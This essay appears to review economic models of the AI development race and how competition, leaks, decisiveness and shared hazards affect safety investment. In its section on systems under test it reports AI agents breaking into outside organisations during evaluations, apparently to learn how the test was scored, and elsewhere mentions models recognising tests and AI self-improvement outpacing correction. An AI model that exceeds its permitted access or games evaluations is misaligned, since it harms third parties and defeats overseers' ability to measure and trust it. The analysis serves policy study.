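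### Safety that customers pay for

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models safety that has commercial value. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancellations damages the agency's reputation. The provider decides how much safety data to train the model on, then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms then add their own safety training and compete for consumers. The cost of accidents falls as the amount of safety data grows.

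Competition leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. That business is a gain for the firm but not for the industry as a whole. Tsoy's formulas put the firms' safety data at about 1.5 times the level that is best for the industry when there are five firms, product similarity is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and accident costs are inversely proportional to the amount of data. This result assumes that the firms do some of the training themselves.

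More competitors don't necessarily bring more safety, because each entrant takes sales from the others, and a firm with fewer sales has less reason to invest in training. Making the firms' products more alike also lowers investment at first, and raises it only once the products are close substitutes. In the formulas for two firms, the turning point is a similarity of 2/3. The two-lab example above, in which easier switching always raised reliability, therefore covers only part of the possible range.

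The provider may invest too little, because it pays for the training while its customers keep part of the benefit. Suppose it sells subscriptions and has half the bargaining power, and its data suit the firms' needs so poorly that 100 of its examples are worth 10 of theirs and 400 are worth 20. As long as the firms also train, the provider collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The firms make up the difference with their own training, so the chatbots end up just as safe, at greater expense, but the firms wouldn't make up a shortfall in protection that their own customers don't want.

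OpenAI and Anthropic act as providers when they sell access to their models. But Tsoy's model has only one provider, so it includes no race between providers, and it leaves out catastrophic risks. The model is a good counterexample to the claim that competition always erodes safety, but it gives no reason to expect the market to prevent a disaster.

### Speed and safety paid for from one budget

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, still treat safety as a single quantity, but firms in their model must divide limited resources between safety and speed. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Putting resources into speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while putting them into safety delays AGI but lowers the risk of "doom",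 a catastrophe that hurts every firm. The baseline model cannot show whether a richer industry would be safer, because only the differences between teams' capability scores matter, and raising every score by the same amount would change nothing.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of doom. The reason is probably close to the one behind the 1/n in the baseline formula: a firm with many rivals is unlikely to win, so it has less reason to spend on making a win safe. The result applies most directly to mergers and break-ups, which don't change the total resources. It applies less directly to a new lab with new investors, which adds resources as well as a competitor.

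The model also has a critical market size. When there are more firms than this, the expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that does it, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

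For example, suppose success is worth 1 to the winner and doom costs every firm 1. If a rival working alone would have a 60% risk of causing doom, a firm that stays out has an expected payoff of −0.6. If the firm joins, suppose it has an even chance of winning and the risk stays the same. Winning is then worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and losing is worth −0.6, for an average of −0.4. Joining is better than staying out, although both firms would prefer the 0 they would get if nobody built AGI. Joining would still be better if the added competition raised the risk to 70%, since the expected payoff would be −0.55. Mutual restraint is also an equilibrium in this example, because a firm racing alone would expect −0.2, but each firm has to trust the other. The baseline model cannot represent this situation, because no payoff in it is below 0 and one of the teams always builds the AI.

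Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they can also make it safer, because developers can increase both safety and capability, but they make it more dangerous once the number of firms passes the critical size. One explanation is that a firm with few competitors has something worth protecting, while a firm in a crowded market races mainly because others do, and hurries more when its rivals are better funded. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk when there are few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of firms and then supporting those that remain.

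That advice depends on the prediction that more firms mean more risk, but one of the same economists had earlier found the reverse. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, analysed a game in which players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. Each player chooses how far to push that one activity and has no separate budget for safety. Whether more competitors raise or lower the risk can therefore depend on how a modeller represents safety, even when the players and the prize are much the same.

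### When safety or computing power gets cheaper

Research that reduces how much speed developers must give up for safety may also lead them to take more risk. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is a tool for exploring whether breakthroughs in AI safety always lead to safer AI systems. In its model, a breakthrough makes a system with a given performance safer, and competing developers respond by building a more powerful, riskier one. People also discuss this effect, called risk compensation, in connection with seat belts and bicycle helmets.

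Competition can wipe out the whole benefit of an advance in safety, according to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* by Modeling Cooperation, the group that implemented the model. The exception is a developer that has already pushed performance so far that any more would be prohibitively expensive. It cannot convert new safety into performance, so the risk falls. Small advances in safety may therefore help most when developers care little about safety to begin with. In the model, a breakthrough makes the world more dangerous only under two restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this outcome highly unlikely in practice.

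The baseline model can reproduce this result and also its opposite. Suppose a breakthrough gives every team an amount g of safety for free, so that an AI works with probability s + g. Repeating the earlier derivation gives

s + g = µ/(en).

The right-hand side hasn't changed, so teams reduce their own precautions by exactly g. In the baseline race between two labs with a 25% risk, if each lab gets 0.1 of safety for free, it cuts its own contribution from 0.75 to 0.65, and the risk stays at 25%. The risk falls only if g exceeds 0.75, because the labs then have no precautions left to cut.

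Now suppose the breakthrough instead reduces the speed a lab loses for each unit of safety to a fraction z of what it was. The score becomes c − zs, and the equilibrium is s = µ/(zen). If each unit of safety slows a lab 10% less, each lab chooses a safety level of about 0.83 and the risk falls from 25% to about 17%. The risk falls because labs now gain less speed by cutting corners, whereas a breakthrough that adds safety without slowing labs leaves that reward unchanged. A training method that makes every model somewhat safer without slowing development might therefore achieve nothing in a race, but a way to run the same tests in half the time would help. The expression c − s doesn't distinguish between these two cases, though the difference matters to anyone funding safety research.

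Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, allow the trade-off itself to vary. Developers buy compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, and divide it between performance and safety. With Xₚ spent on performance and Xₛ on safety, performance and the odds of avoiding a disaster are

p = B·Xₚᵝ and s = A·Xₛᵅ/pᶿ.

A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to more compute. The exponent θ measures the safety tax, which is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Safety and performance are substitutes if θ is positive, so more of one means less of the other for the same compute, and complements if θ is negative. Jensen and colleagues think θ could be negative in markets where only safe products sell, such as the market for self-driving cars. Even there, they expect a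 trade-off when the maker decides whether to let the car drive itself in cities as well as on motorways.

In this model, raising the price of compute makes identical developers safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. For example, a developer with α = β = 0.5 might start with 4 to 1 odds of avoiding a disaster, or an 80% chance. If cheaper compute lets it double its spending on both safety and performance, its odds change by a factor of 2 to the power 0.5 − 0.5θ. Its chance of avoiding a disaster rises to about 83% if θ = 0.5, but falls to about 77% if θ = 1.5, because the extra performance then reduces safety more than the extra safety work increases it. The full model has to be solved by computer, and Jensen and colleagues checked the claim about compute prices and their other claims at many parameter values instead of proving them.

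They also find that a modest subsidy to one developer can increase the risk of a disaster, while a large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely because the developer no longer has to worry about rivals. Jensen concludes in a summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, that changing prices is not an especially promising policy and that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit are probably much better.

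In the models of Bueno de Mesquita et al. and Jensen et al., a richer industry can be safer or more dangerous, but for different reasons. In the first model, the outcome depends on how many firms there are, and in the second, on how quickly safety becomes harder as performance grows. A government that restricts chip sales to make the race safer is guessing about both factors.

### The case for keeping the trade-off

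A chip running safety tests can't train a stronger model at the same time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models this by dividing the same compute among capability research, safety research and customer services, with shares that add up to one. Bova and colleagues, who use the baseline set-up, justify the speed penalty by the cost of meeting stricter technical standards. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) goes further, claiming that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety, and that a race would divert time and resources from safety research.

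An economist can defend the trade-off even when safety helps sell the product. A profit-seeking lab will keep improving reliability until the last improvement costs as much as it earns. Any further improvement loses money, however much customers valued the earlier ones. On this view, s = 0 represents the precautions a lab would take for purely commercial reasons, and s measures what it does beyond them.

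I think this defence works for a single lab at a single moment, but less well for comparing races, because the commercial starting point differs between them. In the example with two labs, tougher competition raised reliability from 0.2 to 0.5, and a model that counts only the extra precautions would leave that change out.

A lab can also do more safety research without slowing down, or slow down without doing more safety research, but the term c − s treats going slower and being more careful as the same act. If a lab splits its compute among capability research, safety research and customer services, it can move chips from customer services to safety research, which costs it revenue but doesn't slow capability research. In the calibration of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, making every racing lab spend 25% of its compute on safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk of catastrophe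 from 75% to 53.6%. A shared rule on how much compute goes to capability research lowers it to 4.1%, partly because safety knowledge has more time to accumulate.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a trade-off between safety and usefulness as a very useful model for some situations and a poor one for others, because a precaution's political feasibility may not depend mainly on how much usefulness it sacrifices. It also notes that capability research can make room for more safety, since a developer with a more useful system can give up some of that usefulness.

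### Measuring the exchange rate

Nobody has yet reliably estimated how much a unit of safety slows a lab down. The 5% and 50% compute shares in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and the rule that quadrupling the safety share makes safety knowledge grow 1.5 times as fast are all assumptions.

The most direct test would be to train the same base model with and without a particular safety measure and compare the results. Researchers could then convert any loss of performance into a delay, whose length depends on how performance scales with compute. Suppose compute doubles every six months, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes, and the measure lowers performance by 2%. If performance grows with the square root of compute, a lab needs about 4% more compute to recover the loss, which takes about 11 days. If performance grows only with the tenth root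 of compute, the lab needs about 22% more, which takes just under two months.

A lab's records of testing times and release dates would not be enough to measure how much testing delays a release, because labs probably spend longest testing the models that worry them most, and those models may be late for other reasons. A lab could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which of its minor releases get an extra week of testing, then counting the faults found and the sales lost. Comparing sales before and after a change in safeguards, with the model otherwise the same, would show whether customers value the safeguards or only tolerate them.

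It is harder to measure how much safety a lab gains by slowing down. Jensen and colleagues note that far less research exists on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does, although some safety benchmarks show a similar pattern. Those benchmarks measure things like harmful answers, which are common enough to count, unlike catastrophes. A model that recognises when it is being tested can also score well without being any less likely to cause a catastrophe.

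## A fixed finish line and a prize for the winner

A lab has a reason to give up safety for speed only if speed wins it something. In the baseline model, speed can win everything because of three assumptions: the race has a finish line, the lab with the highest score always reaches it first, and the winner keeps the prize for good.

These assumptions can fail separately. The car market has no finish line, but the company with the best car of the year still earns more than its rivals. A race to find a new drug ends in a patent that protects the prize, but a weaker team may find the molecule first by luck. So even if AI has no finish line, labs may still gain from being ahead.

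### When a lead only improves the odds

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. They keep the rest of the baseline model, with two states as the players, and add a contest success function, a formula that turns a lead into a chance of winning. A state whose score is g points ahead wins with probability

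1/(1 + exp(−mg)).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, chance alone determines the winner. As m grows, a smaller lead is enough to win, and the baseline model is the limit as m approaches infinity. Emery-Xu and colleagues justify the change by arguing that research involves luck, so a team with fewer resources sometimes makes the discovery first.

A simple case shows what luck does to safety. Suppose two labs know that they are exactly level, and both choose safety level s. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by εm/4, because m/4 is the slope of the formula at a tie. As in the baseline model, turning a loss into a win is worth se, and the cut costs the lab ε/2. Setting se·m/4 equal to 1/2 gives

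s = 2/(me),

with 1 as the upper limit. In the baseline model m is infinite, so level labs that know they are level abandon safety altogether. With any luck in the race, they keep some.

If neither lab knows its own or its rival's capability, each must average the gain from a small cut in safety over every possible capability gap between them. For two labs, the safety level is then mµ²/(4e·ln cosh(mµ/2)), which approaches µ/(2e) as m grows. The table uses µ = 1.5 and full enmity, as in the earlier examples.

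| Decisiveness m | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Safety level of two labs that know they are level | Risk when no capability is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (baseline) | 100% | 0 | 25% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.1 | about 21% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.2 | about 17% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.33 | about 11% |
| 4 | 60% | 0.5 | about 3% |
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 0% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when labs know at most their own capability, risk always rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. When all capabilities are public, they prove only that an infinitely decisive race is riskier than one close to a coin toss. In their simulations of the public case, risk climbs steeply at first, then dips slightly once the decisiveness parameter m passes about 20, probably because a lab with a moderate lead no longer has to fear an unlucky loss.

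Luck also weakens the prediction that more teams mean more danger. With n evenly matched labs, the same reasoning gives s = n/(me(n − 1)). At m = 4 and full enmity, two labs choose a safety level of 0.5, three choose 0.375 and six choose 0.3. The level never falls below 0.25 however many labs enter, whereas in the baseline model it is µ/(en), which falls towards zero. Luck has this effect for the same reason as exponentially distributed capabilities, which is that neither has an upper limit. Enmity keeps its full effect, because e is still in the denominator.

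### Whether rivals should know how they stand

The best-known result of the baseline model is that teams with high enmity become more dangerous when they learn each other's capabilities. In the earlier example of two teams at full enmity, the risk rose from 50% to about 52%. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this holds only in highly decisive races. In their simulation, with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6 and less dangerous when m is below 6. Even at m = 6, a team with a lead of half a point wins 95% of the time.

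The reversal happens because most of the risk comes from close races when capabilities are public, and from weak labs when capabilities are private. A weak lab that doesn't know how capable its rival is cuts corners in case the rival is close enough to beat.

When decisiveness (m) falls, labs that know they are equally capable raise their safety level at once, because the reward for cutting corners is proportional to m. At full enmity, their safety level rises from 0.1 at m = 20 to 0.4 at m = 5. Labs that know only their own capability respond more slowly, because most of them don't expect a tie. In the baseline example with µ = 1.5 and full enmity, two such labs end up 0.25 points apart on average, and a lead of that size still wins more than 99% of the time at m = 20. Decisiveness has to drop a long way before it changes their calculations much, and until then the reckless weaker lab wins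 more often by luck.

In this example, making capabilities public adds little risk even where it adds any. For µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the baseline formulas give a risk of about 49.5% whether capabilities are private or public. Public knowledge is therefore clearly worse only when decisiveness is high but finite, and hardly worse in the limit that the baseline model describes.

The direction of the effect still matters for policy, because a rule that made labs publish their capabilities would raise the risk in a highly decisive race and lower it in a less decisive one. A regulator would therefore need to know m, the race's decisiveness, which nobody has measured for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that m is high when a technology is a new version of an existing one and low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and both descriptions fit parts of AI development.

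Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model mainly with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the US government could forecast how long the work would take and spent heavily to speed it up. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to rising decisiveness. But the United States also entered the war between those dates, which must have raised enmity, and the model also predicts less safety when enmity rises.

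Their example of the danger of private knowledge is the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, and the United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had only 4, compared with its own 40. This is good evidence that a state can race to catch a rival that is actually behind. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a state can build more missiles without building them less carefully.

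Emery-Xu and colleagues treat m as fixed and known to both sides, though they mention that it could change during a race or that one side could misjudge it. In the formulas above, a lab's safety level depends on what it believes m to be. Two evenly matched labs that think m is 10 when it is 4 will choose a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.5.

### The case that AI has no finish line

Scott Alexander disputed the other two assumptions in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten written before GPT-5 came out. He asked who won the electricity race, the car race and the computer race. Pioneers such as Thomas Edison and Henry Ford got rich, but the balance of power between countries didn't change, and every developed country now has all three technologies.

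Alexander thinks AI resembles the stealth bomber more than nuclear weapons, because a country two years behind still has AI, just a worse version. When the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies were left with planes that were somewhat easier to detect. But a country without nuclear weapons had to rely on ordinary bombs, he argued, since there was no slightly worse nuclear weapon that could destroy half a city.

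This argument works better for states than for companies. Edison became rich, even though his fortune didn't make the United States an empire. A lab whose founders and investors want to match Ford's success has a reason to hurry even if every rival eventually catches up.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) make a more detailed case against a lasting prize. They write about the contest between the United States and China, and argue that a lead can even help the country that is behind. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model,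 R1, four months later.

Rivals can also obtain the leader's knowledge without its consent. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. Arbel and Tokson report that, according to Anthropic, three Chinese companies did this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They add that a serious race would bring more espionage, and that private companies' data centres are easier targets than the government facilities that guard nuclear secrets.

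Some technologies don't leak like this. Arbel and Tokson name stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to print the most advanced chips. The leaders in both fields have stayed ahead for decades because their advantage comes from factories, capital and manufacturing skills that nobody can copy from a published paper. Alexander, however, treats a lead in stealth aircraft as one that doesn't much matter. AI depends both on algorithms, which spread quickly, and on the chips needed to run them, which don't. Of the world's AI computing power added since 2022, 72% has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

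Arbel and Tokson think a state could win permanently only by using a temporary lead to disable its rival, for instance by conquering it or threatening it with annihilation. They consider that a moral abomination and point out that it isn't what people normally mean by winning a race. They are less certain about markets. They expect customers to switch between models according to cost and convenience, but concede that there are good arguments on both sides about whether any company can build a lasting advantage.

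Leaks do not necessarily make a race safer. A lab that can copy the winner within months loses little by coming second, so leaks lower enmity, e. But labs that copy each other are also closer in capability, so leaks lower µ as well. The risk is highest when µ is low but e stays high because the labs' leaders still believe that the winner will keep the prize. In the baseline race between two labs that know neither their own capability nor each other's, each chooses a safety level of µ/(2e). If leaks halve both µ and e, the safety level stays at 0.75 and the risk at 25%. If they halve only µ, the safety level falls to 0.375 and the risk rises to 62.5%.

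### How long leads last

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

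The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times", but the new leader often came from the same company as the old one. On Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's models held the top spot for nearly all of the time from September 2024 to June 2026. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro each led for about three weeks in that period. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5, which took the lead in June 2026, was the first Anthropic model to do so since 2024. It was one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, but a later recalculation by Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 Pro back in front by 0.3 points.

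The players in a race model are companies or states, so the seven-week figure exaggerates how unstable the lead was. But the margins were thin. GPT-5.5 Pro was about five points ahead of its closest rival when it came out in April 2026, and Fable 5 closed that gap in less than seven weeks.

The lead moved between companies more often in the autumn. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was just behind them, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Bogaart and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead alone in November with 174. It also passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a separate index run by Artificial Analysis, according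 to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, eight days after Fable 5.2, going by the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

Who is ahead also depends on what one measures. Lee found that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. This fits Arbel and Tokson's expectation that competition will continue on several fronts, and it is hard to represent in any race model that uses a single score.

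Frequent changes of leader don't show how decisive the race is. If the labs are nearly level, the lead will change often even when the best model always wins, and if m is low, it will do so even when one lab is clearly stronger. The index also ranks only models that someone has been able to test, so a company could be months ahead with a system it hasn't released.

The distance between the leaders and everyone else is a better measure of leakage. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best models overall. For January to May 2026, it put the lag at four months and the gap at 8 points. The four-month estimate is generous to open-weight models, because one counts as having caught up unless the older leader is significantly better. If the open-weight model must score strictly higher, the lag is six months. Even six months may be too short, because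 open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and leading labs don't always release their best systems. On cybersecurity tasks, Mantell and Stewart reported a lag of six to seven months in October.

These figures support the claim that a leader's capabilities spread to others, since a capability that only one company had in spring is free to download by winter. But a six-month lead can still be valuable, because it is long enough to sign up customers or to find weaknesses in a rival's software before the rival does. There is also no sign that the lag is shrinking.

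### Automated AI research as a finish line

People who believe in a finish line usually place it at the point where AI systems can do AI research themselves. The first lab to get there would have better researchers than its rivals, those researchers would build still better ones, and a small lead could grow into a large one. The employees who asked in July 2026 for tools to pace automated AI development evidently took this possibility seriously. Alexander accepts that AI would be a race in this case, and only in this case, but he doubts it will happen while computing power is the main constraint.

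Since September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a lab that is three months ahead leads by 3.5 points. If automated research made progress ten times as fast for any lab that reached a certain level, the leader would get there first and gain 35 points in the three months before its rival did. The rival would then speed up too and still be only three months behind, but the leader would be ahead by 35 points, which would have taken two and a half years to gain at the old pace.

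Arbel and Tokson reply that such an advantage lasts only if self-improvement brings exponential returns, and they doubt that it will. Technologies normally have diminishing returns, and each increase in the computing power used to train a model has so far produced a smaller improvement than the one before. They expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to become the main limits, and competitors may be better able than American labs to supply some of these. If so, rivals will catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves.

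The example suggests that exponential growth is neither necessary nor sufficient. A temporary burst of speed is enough to create a large gap in capability, and even under exponential growth a rival on the same path arrives only a few months later. The outcome depends on whether the leader can use those months to do something the rival cannot undo, such as sabotaging the rival's data centres or buying up the supply of chips. That act would then be the finish line, and automated research would only be the means of reaching it.

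The finish line might also be one that nobody should want to cross. Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that if an AI improves itself overnight, its makers have no chance to correct its faults at one level before it reaches the next. In the baseline model, the winner's AI would then be unlikely to work, whatever precautions the lab took, so winning would be worth little. A lab that believed this would have much less reason to race towards the threshold, though it might still prefer to get there before a rival it trusted even less.

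The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle whether the threshold is near. A growing feedback loop should make progress speed up, but Epoch AI found a steady gain of 14 points a year. The scale of the index is partly a convention, though, so a straight line on it doesn't prove that the underlying progress is constant. Bogaart and colleagues describe the latest score, Fable 5.2's 174, as higher than the trend before Astra would have predicted. By the October scores, it beat the previous best by up to seven points, or about half a year's progress. One model above the trend could be the start of an acceleration or just a good model, and its score doesn't show whether AI systems did the research behind it.

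A more direct test is to give AI systems research work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, to see whether they could automate the organisation. Mantell and Stewart wrote that the answer was "not yet". Epoch AI studies AI models and doesn't build them, so the result is only weak evidence about the engineering and experiments that take up most of a lab's time.

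A large share of AI-written code at one lab wouldn't restore the finish line by itself, because its rivals could be automating just as quickly. Stronger evidence would be one company's lead over its nearest competitor widening through several generations of models, with competitors taking longer to match each release than they took to match the one before. That would mean knowledge was no longer leaking fast enough to offset the leader's advantage. So far the opposite has happened. Fable 5 closed a five-point gap in weeks, and three companies were within a few points of each other in October.

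Outsiders could miss the change, though, if a lab used its best system only for its own research. To detect it, someone would have to compare unreleased models across companies and measure how long the same research project takes with and without them.

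## Disaster caused only by the winner

In the baseline model, a losing team's recklessness does no harm, because the game ends when the first powerful AI arrives and the other teams' systems never run. This assumption makes sense if the first system decides the outcome on its first day. It fits less well if the winner's lead lasts weeks or months. A lab that finishes three months behind will soon be running a system as capable as the winner's, with whatever precautions it took during the race.

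### Counting the loser's precautions

Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the rule in an extension of their two-state model. Overall safety becomes a weighted sum of the winner's safety level, with weight γ, and the loser's, with weight 1 − γ, where γ is between 0.5 and 1. They reason that a race usually involves a series of risky tests, and that the eventual loser carries out some of them. In the space race, for example, the United States failed to launch a satellite in December 1957 and succeeded two months later.

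Suppose the winner chose a safety level of 0.8 and the loser chose 0.4. If γ is 1, as in the baseline model, the risk of disaster is 20%. If γ is 0.5, overall safety is 0.6 and the risk is 40%. This still treats the disaster as a single event, as if only one of the two systems, picked at random, could cause it. If both systems run and either can independently cause a disaster, the probability of avoiding one is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so the risk is 68%.

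The difference in risk between averaging the labs' safety levels and treating their disasters as independent grows with the number of labs. If six labs each have a safety level of 0.9, the risk of disaster is 10% when their safety levels are averaged and 47% when any lab can independently cause the disaster.

### How labs respond when the loser counts

Labs that know how their precautions count will not keep the same safety levels. Take two labs that know neither their own capability nor each other's. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε still brings a lab the baseline benefit of ε·se/µ, but the cost of the cut is different. In the half of cases where the lab wins, the cut makes success less likely by only γε, because the rival's precautions supply the rest of the protection. In the half where it loses, the cut makes the rival's success less likely by (1 − γ)ε, and the lab values that success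 at 1 − e. Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives

s = µ/(2e) − µ(1 − γ)/2,

with 1 as the upper limit. The first term is the baseline result for two labs. Giving weight to the loser subtracts the same amount from it whatever the enmity. With µ = 1.5 and full enmity, equal weights reduce each lab's safety level from 0.75 to 0.375, and the risk rises from 25% to 62.5%. The whole increase comes from behaviour, since both labs choose the same level and averaging two equal numbers changes nothing.

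Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect. It is a form of moral hazard in which a lab takes less care when part of the benefit goes to someone else and when someone else's care can substitute for its own. They mention a parallel in air pollution, where states have cut sulphur emissions far more than nitrogen oxides since 1985 because a state that cuts sulphur keeps more of the benefit.

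Independent disasters have a different effect because one lab's care cannot make up for the other's carelessness. Repeating the derivation with a success probability of s × s gives s = µ/e − µ/2. The table compares the three rules, first with safety levels fixed at 0.8 and 0.4 and then with two labs that adjust to the rule, again with µ = 1.5 and full enmity.

| Whose system can cause the disaster | Risk with levels fixed at 0.8 and 0.4 | Risk after two labs adjust |
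|---|---|---|
| Winner's only | 20% | 25% |
| Weighted sum, γ = 0.5 | 40% | 62.5% |
| Either, independently | 68% | about 44% |

The rule that looked most dangerous with fixed safety levels is no longer the worst once labs adjust those levels. At an enmity of 0.9, it is slightly safer than the baseline, with a risk of 16% compared with 17%. A lab that would partly welcome its rival's success has a reason to be careful even if it expects to lose, because its own system could ruin that success. But the result is fragile. Mutual recklessness is also an equilibrium, because if one lab abandons safety altogether, the other's precautions achieve nothing. Adding a third lab also raises the risk at full enmity from 44% to 87.5%, compared with a rise from 25% to 50% in the baseline.

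The finding that shared responsibility makes labs careless therefore depends on the weighted sum. It applies better to dangers that build up from every lab's conduct than to a disaster that any single system could cause. A gradual loss of control over many systems is an example of the first kind.

If each lab knows its own capability, giving weight to the loser's safety has a second effect, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call a selection effect. Weaker labs take more risks and usually lose, so counting the loser's safety means counting the more reckless lab. In the baseline race with µ = 1.5 and full enmity, a lab with capability x chooses a safety level of x/2. The winner's capability averages 1 and the loser's 0.5, so their safety levels average 0.5 and 0.25. Giving them equal weight raises the risk from 50% to 62.5% before either lab changes its behaviour. The public-good effect then leads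 both labs to reduce their safety levels to x/3, which raises the risk to 75%.

Lower enmity can change which states take the most risk. A weak state then takes more care, because its safety level matters to it even when it loses. If both enmity and γ are low enough, every state of below-average capability chooses full safety. The moderately strong states take the most risk, and they are more likely to win. For the case where all capabilities are public, Emery-Xu and colleagues rely on simulations. In these, risk also rises steadily with the loser's weight, and enmity is most harmful when the race is highly decisive and that weight is large.

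Giving weight to the loser's precautions changes which labs a regulator should watch, though it doesn't reverse the baseline's warning about enmity. If only the winner's precautions matter (γ = 1), inspecting the lab about to win would be enough. If the loser's matter too, the labs that have fallen behind need at least as much attention, because they have the most to gain from cutting corners.

### Harm from systems still under test

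In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

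The systems in these cases harmed outside organisations during tests, not while serving customers. Neither lab had to win the race first, so the incidents are good evidence against the idea that only a finished, winning system can do damage. They also complicate the use of testing as a measure of safety, because a race model would count these tests as precautions.

Break-ins are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. Their victims can investigate and repair the damage, and the race goes on. A disaster that destroys everyone's prospects might require abilities that only the leading system has. In that case, γ would be small for break-ins and close to 1 for the disaster in the models, and counting incidents by lab would not reveal the difference.

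### Three labs and one shared hazard

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a working paper by the economist Li Gan, a losing lab can cause the disaster just as the winner can. Three labs each develop their own frontier model, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three stand to earn. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

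Gan describes the danger as a hazard, the rate at which disaster occurs given that it has not yet happened. A hazard of 1% a month gives a probability of about 11% over a year. Some of the risk comes from using a dangerous model, and accumulates every month. Each step in capability adds further risk, because it means training a stronger model whose properties are still unknown. Safety research reduces both risks, so a slower lab knows more when it reaches each step, but it is exposed to the danger for longer.

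Under the paper's main assumptions, the extra knowledge gained by waiting justifies the delay. When labs put half of their computing power into capability research, a further month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.083 out of a total of 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% probability of catastrophe. Whether a lab accepts the delay depends on which other labs are slowing down.

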